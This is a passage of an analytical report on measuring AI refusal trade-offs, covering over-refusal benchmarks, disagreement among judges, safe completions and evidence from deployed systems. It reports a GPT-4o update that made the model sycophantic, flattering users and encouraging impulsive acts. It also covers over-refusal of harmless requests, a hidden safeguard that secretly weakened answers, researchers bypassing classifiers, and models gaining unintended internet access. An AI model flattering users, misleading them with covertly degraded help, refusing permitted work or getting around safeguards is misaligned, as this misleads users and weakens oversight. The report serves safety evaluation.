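*Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (Kim, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025), the method's predecessor, included a comparison of this kind. It trained models on reinforcement learning data with 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% harmful prompts. Varying the mix gave several combinations of safety and compliance for each training method, so the paper could compare whole trade-offs instead of single points. Using reinforcement learning to train a model to reason about safety gave a better trade-off than supervised fine-tuning or training without reasoning. A developer who loosens a KL penalty could compare values of β in the same way, by training at several mixes with each value.

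### Saturated tests, judges and classifiers

Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, gave six current models the prompts from ten public test sets and found the classic over-refusal sets close to saturated, meaning that the models rarely refused the harmless requests in them. On such sets, a few refusals can change d′ substantially. If one model refuses seven of XSTest's 250 harmless requests, another refuses one, and both refuse the same share of harmful requests, their d′ values differ by about 0.7. A developer who loosens a threshold and uses only a saturated test may see almost no benefit, because the model had almost no refusals left to remove.

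The conversation before a request also affects the result. Jordan asked nine models for negative opinions about types of institution, either immediately or after a harmless factual question on the same topic. Asking the factual question first reduced compliance in all nine, by 4 to 35 percentage points. Most refusal tests use isolated requests, so they may give the wrong refusal threshold for longer conversations.

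Judges can disagree about whether a response is a refusal. Gupta and Tanwisuth had a Llama-3.1-8B model label each response three times with differently worded instructions. The three labels matched for 80% of the responses finally classed as compliance but only 62% of those classed as refusals. A human rater who checked 105 responses agreed with the final label on 69%. Of the 27 responses that the rater considered safe help, such as declining part of a request and offering an alternative, the automated judge labeled only five as safe help, 15 as compliance and six as refusals. Of these two kinds of error, only mislabeling safe help as refusal affects the study's d′, which counts both safe help and compliance as non-refusals.

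Keyword filters can also make a change in wording look like a large reduction in over-refusal. Lu and colleagues detected refusals of harmless prompts by searching for typical phrases. This method could miss most refusals from a model that Kim and Kim trained on rationales alone, because those refusals contain an explanation of the danger but no stock apology. Kim and Kim avoided this problem by using a language model as the judge.

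The rule for settling disagreements between judges can also move the measured threshold. Jordan counted a response as compliance only if two judges from different companies both labeled it that way. This is a cautious way to measure compliance, but treating all other responses as refusals would raise both H and F and make a model look stricter.

In commercial systems, a separate classifier can block a request, and Jordan logged these blocks separately from the models' own refusals. Suppose a system refuses 10% of harmless requests and its classifier makes three-quarters of those refusals. Retraining the model to refuse less could lower the total to 7.5% at best, while loosening the classifier could lower it to as little as 2.5% without changing the model.

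Researchers must decide whether to measure the model or the whole system. Gupta and Tanwisuth excluded empty responses that a provider had blocked. That makes sense for studying the model, but it may remove some of the most dangerous requests from the sample. Someone assessing the risk to users should count those blocks as refusals.

### Safe completions

OpenAI now trains its models to give safe answers to many requests they would once have refused. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes the training method, which judges the safety of the output instead of the apparent intent of the request. The reward penalizes unsafe content in proportion to its severity and gives credit for indirect help. If a request has both legitimate and dangerous uses, a model might explain the general principles but leave out details that someone could act on. OpenAI reported that GPT-5, which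 it trained this way, was safer than o3 on such requests, failed less severely and gave much more helpful answers.

These answers are hard to score in a count of refusals. Suppose an old model refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests and 20 of 100 harmless ones, for a d′ of 2.12. A new model gives the following responses.

| Requests | Refused | Safe partial answer | Full answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful | 40 | 55 | 5 |
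| 100 harmless | 4 | 16 | 80 |

If partial answers count as compliance, H is 40% and F is 4%, and d′ falls to 1.50. If they count as refusals, H is 95% and F is 20%, and d′ rises to 2.49. Yet the new model gives half as many harmful answers and helps at least partly with 16 more harmless requests. It would be clearer to define H as the share of harmful requests that get no harmful content, and F as the share of harmless requests that get inadequate help. If the 16 partial answers to harmless requests are good enough for their users, F is 4% and d′ is 3.40.

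Studies differ in which responses they count as refusals. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* counts indirect refusals, while Gupta and Tanwisuth don't count safe alternatives. Comparing d′ between such studies can therefore be misleading even if they use the same requests. *ALTSTEER* (2026) presents a method that makes refusals more explanatory and constructive while trying to preserve the boundary between refusing and helping. Ideally it would change neither d′ nor c, but a judge that labeled the new responses as safe help would report fewer refusals.

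### Severity and the right threshold

Discriminability (d′) counts every harmful answer equally. Two systems that each answer 5 of 100 harmful requests, and refuse the same share of harmless ones, have the same d′ even if one wrote five insults and the other wrote five sets of instructions for making a weapon. Training with safe completions could therefore make the remaining failures much less serious without changing d′.

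Severity also affects where the threshold should be. Gupta and Tanwisuth suggest choosing system prompts that set a threshold suited to the relative costs of harmful compliance and false refusal. Under the standard signal detection model, the threshold with the lowest expected cost is

c = (1/d′) × ln[ (1 − p) × cost of a false refusal / (p × cost of a harmful answer) ]

where p is the share of requests that are harmful. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful and d′ is 2.5. If a harmful answer is 1,000 times as costly as a false refusal, the best c is about 0, and the system refuses 89% of harmful requests and 11% of harmless ones. If a harmful answer is 10,000 times as costly, the best c is −0.92, and the system refuses 98.5% of harmful requests and 37% of harmless ones.

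Loosening the threshold from −0.92 to 0 would therefore be an alignment gain under the first set of costs and an alignment loss under the second, though H, F and d′ are identical. A single threshold is also unlikely to be right for all topics. An operator could accept more harmful answers about petty insults than about weapons, and would need to measure H separately for each level of severity to know whether the system is stricter about weapons.

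## Evidence from deployed systems

Companies also loosen constraints on systems already in use, where requests come from real users and mistakes can cause harm. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published accounts of cases where they did this, some of them accidental.

### The launch of Claude Fable 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, went to a small group of vetted organizations. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers that looked for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation (using a model's outputs to train a competing model). Anthropic's apps handled flagged requests with what the company calls a fallback, in which the older, less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user got a notice.

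Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, so any systematic difference in their scores comes from the safeguards. According to Anthropic's system card for the two models (2026), Fable 5 scores about as well as Mythos 5 where the classifiers don't trigger and about as well as Opus 4.8 where they do. Loosening the biology classifier would therefore raise Fable 5's score on a biology benchmark without any training. Users would get better answers, but the underlying model would be no more capable.

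Anthropic had long blocked a narrow set of requests related to biological weapons, but it no longer trusted this to be enough, because its models had become better at real scientific work and well-resourced groups might want their help. In one exercise, six teams, each made up of a biologist and an expert on language models, used Mythos 5 to plan a defense against an engineered crop disease. Two of the three teams without a specialist in plant disease did better than all three teams that had one. If a model can replace that much expertise, a harmful answer does more damage, which justifies a stricter threshold.

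Anthropic therefore sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, knowing that many were harmless. It reported that its classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but this average is a poor measure of the effect on biologists. If 2% of sessions involved biology, the classifiers could trigger in every one of them and the overall rate could still be below 5%.

Users soon complained about the safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *'Access versus catastrophe'*, reports that harmless requests set them off and that some sessions stopped mid-task. For developers who connect their own software to the model, Anthropic's default was to block a flagged request without passing it to Opus, which may explain some of these interruptions. The founder of a company that routes requests to AI models told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions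 (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). Such complaints are good evidence of false alarms but cannot reveal misses, since someone who got help with a weapon would have no reason to complain.

### Safeguards that users could not see

At launch, Fable 5 also had a safeguard against helping other companies develop frontier AI models, and this one was hidden. Fortune (2026) reported that users who asked for this help could get a deliberately weakened answer without knowing it. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. The original system card, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, listed steering vectors and changes to the user's prompt among the methods. Critics objected that a tool should either do what they ask or openly refuse. Anthropic replaced the hidden safeguard with a visible fallback to Opus within 48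 hours.

Hidden safeguards also make a model harder to measure. When a fallback is visible, users can report false alarms and researchers can count the blocked questions in a benchmark. If the safeguard instead weakens answers without telling users, a low score could mean either that the model can't do the task or that the safeguard interfered. Removing the safeguard would then look like a capability gain. The affected requests were a tiny share of traffic, but they came from people building AI models, who are also likely to run such tests.

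### What Anthropic published about misses

Three days after the launch, the US government applied export controls to both models, and Anthropic suspended them until July 1. The government had learned that Amazon researchers could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and get it to identify software vulnerabilities. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic announced a new cybersecurity classifier that blocked the researchers' technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flagged more harmless coding requests, but Anthropic did not publish how many more.

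According to the same post, Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. It calls this a safety margin, and it made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

On August 7, Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in the company's testing. Over several weeks, Anthropic had rewritten the rules for what is allowed and blocked, asked experts for comments, produced new training data from the rules, and retrained the classifier. Questions about lab results, symptoms and school biology would now mostly reach Fable 5. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design would still go to an Opus model, by then Opus 5.

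Anthropic wrote that it had verified that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research, but it gave no miss rate. For cybersecurity, it had reported at launch that an outside partner sent Fable 5 harmful requests about cyberattacks, with and without 30 public techniques for getting around safeguards, and that the model complied with none. More than 1,000 hours of bug bounty testing had also produced no universal jailbreak (a prompt that unlocks a whole class of harmful behavior), although UK AISI had made progress toward one. The launch post has no comparable results for the biology classifier.

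The September release of Fable 5.1 did not fill this gap. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model has a section on how well the safeguards cover harmful cyber requests, but its table of contents lists no equivalent section for biology. Axios reported an 85% cut in biology interventions with this release too. Since Anthropic kept the same biological safeguards, that figure probably refers to the August reduction rather than a further one.

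### Two ways to get 85% fewer blocks

Anthropic says the August update made the classifier better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones, which would raise discriminability (d′). Its diagram also shows the boundary for blocking moving closer to the harmful requests, which would raise the response criterion (c). Either change could reduce blocks by 85%.

In a hypothetical month, Fable 5 gets 100,000 biology requests and should block the 1,000 that are harmful. The launch classifier blocks 80,000, including 990 of the harmful ones. The new classifier blocks 12,000, which is 85% fewer.

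| Hypothetical classifier | Total blocks | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests blocked | Harmful requests missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 80,000 | 79,010 | 990 | 10 |
| Updated, with better judgment | 12,000 | 11,010 | 990 | 10 |
| Updated, with a looser threshold only | 12,000 | 11,385 | 615 | 385 |

The last row assumes the standard signal detection model and keeps d′ at its original value of about 1.5. In the row above it, d′ rises to about 3.5. Users would have almost the same experience with either updated classifier, because harmful requests are such a small part of the total. The classifiers would differ in the share of harmful requests they miss, which is 1% with the higher d′ and 38.5% with the lower.

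The real update is probably closer to the classifier with better judgment, because Anthropic retrained the classifier instead of only moving a cut-off, and a question about a blood test is easy to tell from one about designing a virus. A classifier that blocks nearly a whole subject can stop blocking its safest parts with little loss of safety. But Anthropic warns that sophisticated attackers disguise dangerous work as ordinary research. These requests are the most likely to get past the classifier when the safety margin shrinks.

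Anthropic could estimate the increase in misses by running both classifiers on the same traffic and checking the requests that only the old one blocks. In the hypothetical month there are 68,000 of these, and with the looser threshold 375 of them are harmful, so more than 99% of random samples of 1,000 would contain at least one harmful request. This would not work if harmful requests were much rarer. If there were only 10 in the month, the looser threshold would let about four more through, and about 95% of samples would contain none of them.

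For harm that rare, Anthropic would need to test both classifiers on prompts already known to be harmful, including disguised ones. If the new classifier missed five out of 500, the 95% confidence interval for its miss rate would extend to about 2.3%. Anthropic may have good reasons to keep the prompts secret, since they could show attackers what gets through, but publishing an overall miss rate would tell attackers very little.

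### Eleven months without the classifiers

Even an accurate classifier protects only the traffic that passes through it. A week after the biology update, Anthropic published a risk report disclosing that, from May 2025 to April 2026, its classifiers for biological weapons had not run on any traffic from the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. According to the report's figures, which Constantin (2026) gives in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, about 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. The vast majority of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

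Outside vendors had vetted these workers, but according to Anthropic, many vendors could not have screened out even a person with basic technical training who wanted to make a known type of weapon. The gap arose because a setting meant for internal use turned off both blocking and logging. Without logs, the company could find harmful requests only by reviewing the raw transcripts.

Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people had sent during the period and flag harmful biological content. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 came from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to get harmful answers. The remaining 62 came from a total of 133 million exchanges, or about one for every two million.

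This is reassuring only to the extent that the review would have caught a careful attacker. Sonnet 5 might also have missed a person who presented weapons work as vaccine research. The red-teaming sessions offer a partial check. If Anthropic knows how many contained harmful requests, the share Sonnet 5 flagged would show how often it catches such requests, at least when their purpose is not disguised.

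Anthropic wrote that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming job would have been enough. Such a person's harmful requests would look like part of the job, so they could be among the 378 transcripts attributed to red-teaming rather than the remaining 62.

In response, Anthropic retroactively made its February assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons less favorable, though it still rated the risk no higher than "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The classifiers were still off when the company made the February assessment. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* summarizes the August conclusion on biological risk as low but not negligible.

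According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's main worry was that it could have made other mistakes of the same kind. Mowshowitz shares that worry, and the report gives some grounds for it. A few contractors had separately obtained a key that gave them unrestricted access to an earlier Mythos model. In that case, Anthropic had logs to review and judged the risk low. Mowshowitz also points to an evaluation in which models had unintended internet access 141,006 times before anyone noticed.

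Gaps in a classifier's coverage can matter more than its accuracy. Suppose a classifier blocks 99% of the harmful requests it checks but doesn't run on 5% of traffic, and harmful requests are spread evenly. The system then misses about 6% of them, six times the rate found by testing the classifier alone. The share is higher if attackers look for the unprotected route. Laboratory tests of refusals would not reveal this, because the researchers make sure the safeguard is running.

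### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI unintentionally weakened a constraint when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the company's metrics improved. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

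OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, and their relative weights shape the result. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and more recent data. OpenAI believes that, together, these changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". User ratings can favor agreeable answers, so they probably made the shift toward sycophancy larger.

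Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the changes could still be harmful together. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 0.2 higher than a flattering one, and two new signals each score the flattering answer 0.4 higher. If one new signal gets 20% of the weight, the honest answer still leads by 0.08 (0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.4). If each gets 20%, the flattering answer leads by 0.04. In an ablation that added only one signal at a time, honest answers would still score higher.

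Before release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. But these A/B tests usually measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the update had also made a training reward. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery could therefore do well in both training and the A/B test, much as a policy can score well on both a proxy reward and a gold reward that share a weakness.

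Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. None explicitly flagged sycophancy, and several were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, and its safety tests focused mostly on malicious users seeking direct harm. The company released the model despite the testers' unease because the metrics were good and users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

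The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use and feedback that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the problem and began restoring the previous version on Monday. It has since said that it will add sycophancy tests to its release process and block a launch over behavior problems even when A/B tests look good.

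The episode is strong evidence that a model can become less aligned while its users' ratings improve, but weaker evidence about the cause. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish results from training the same update without the new reward. Restoring the old model showed that the update was responsible, but not which part of it.

### What real use can reveal

OpenAI noticed the sycophancy within days, while Anthropic's classifiers were off for 11 months. One reason is that flattery was common and anyone using ChatGPT could see it. Real use readily exposes failures like this, including ones no one had thought to test for. OpenAI wrote that it had not fully recognized how many people used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, where flattery can do the most damage.

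Rare failures are much harder to find. OpenAI put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first post about the rollback. A problem that affects one user in 100,000 each week would reach 5,000 people, but a week-long A/B test with 10,000 users would miss it entirely about 90% of the time. Users trying to build a biological weapon would be far rarer still, and they would try to hide it.

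A lack of known misuse cases is weak evidence that a looser safeguard is safe. Anthropic's threat intelligence report (2026) describes malicious operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in areas that include biological misuse. Only one case involved a Fable or Mythos-class model, and it concerned distillation. This is consistent with the safeguards working, but Fable 5 was publicly available for only about two months of that period, and for less than one month with the looser biology classifier. The report also covers only operations that Anthropic detected.

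The effect of a single change to a deployed system is also usually hard to isolate. Between June and August, Anthropic suspended Fable 5 for more than two weeks, replaced its cybersecurity classifier, switched the fallback model from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, and loosened the biology classifier. Any of these could explain a change in misuse or user satisfaction over the summer. The users change too. Biologists who gave up on Fable 5 in June may have returned in August, so the number of blocks in real use could have fallen by less than 85% even if the classifier performed as it did in testing. Randomly assigning users to the old or new classifier would remove most of these problems for common outcomes such as false alarms, but it would provide little information about rare misuse.

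Finally, the companies decide what to publish. Anthropic gave no miss rate with its figure for biology fallbacks. OpenAI published its detailed account of the GPT-4o update after it had to withdraw the model. The contractor gap became public four months after it ended, though Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with revealing alarming information it did not have to disclose. His favorable view of the risk report depends on the company not having left out its worst findings. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the authority to request an external review of the report but did not.
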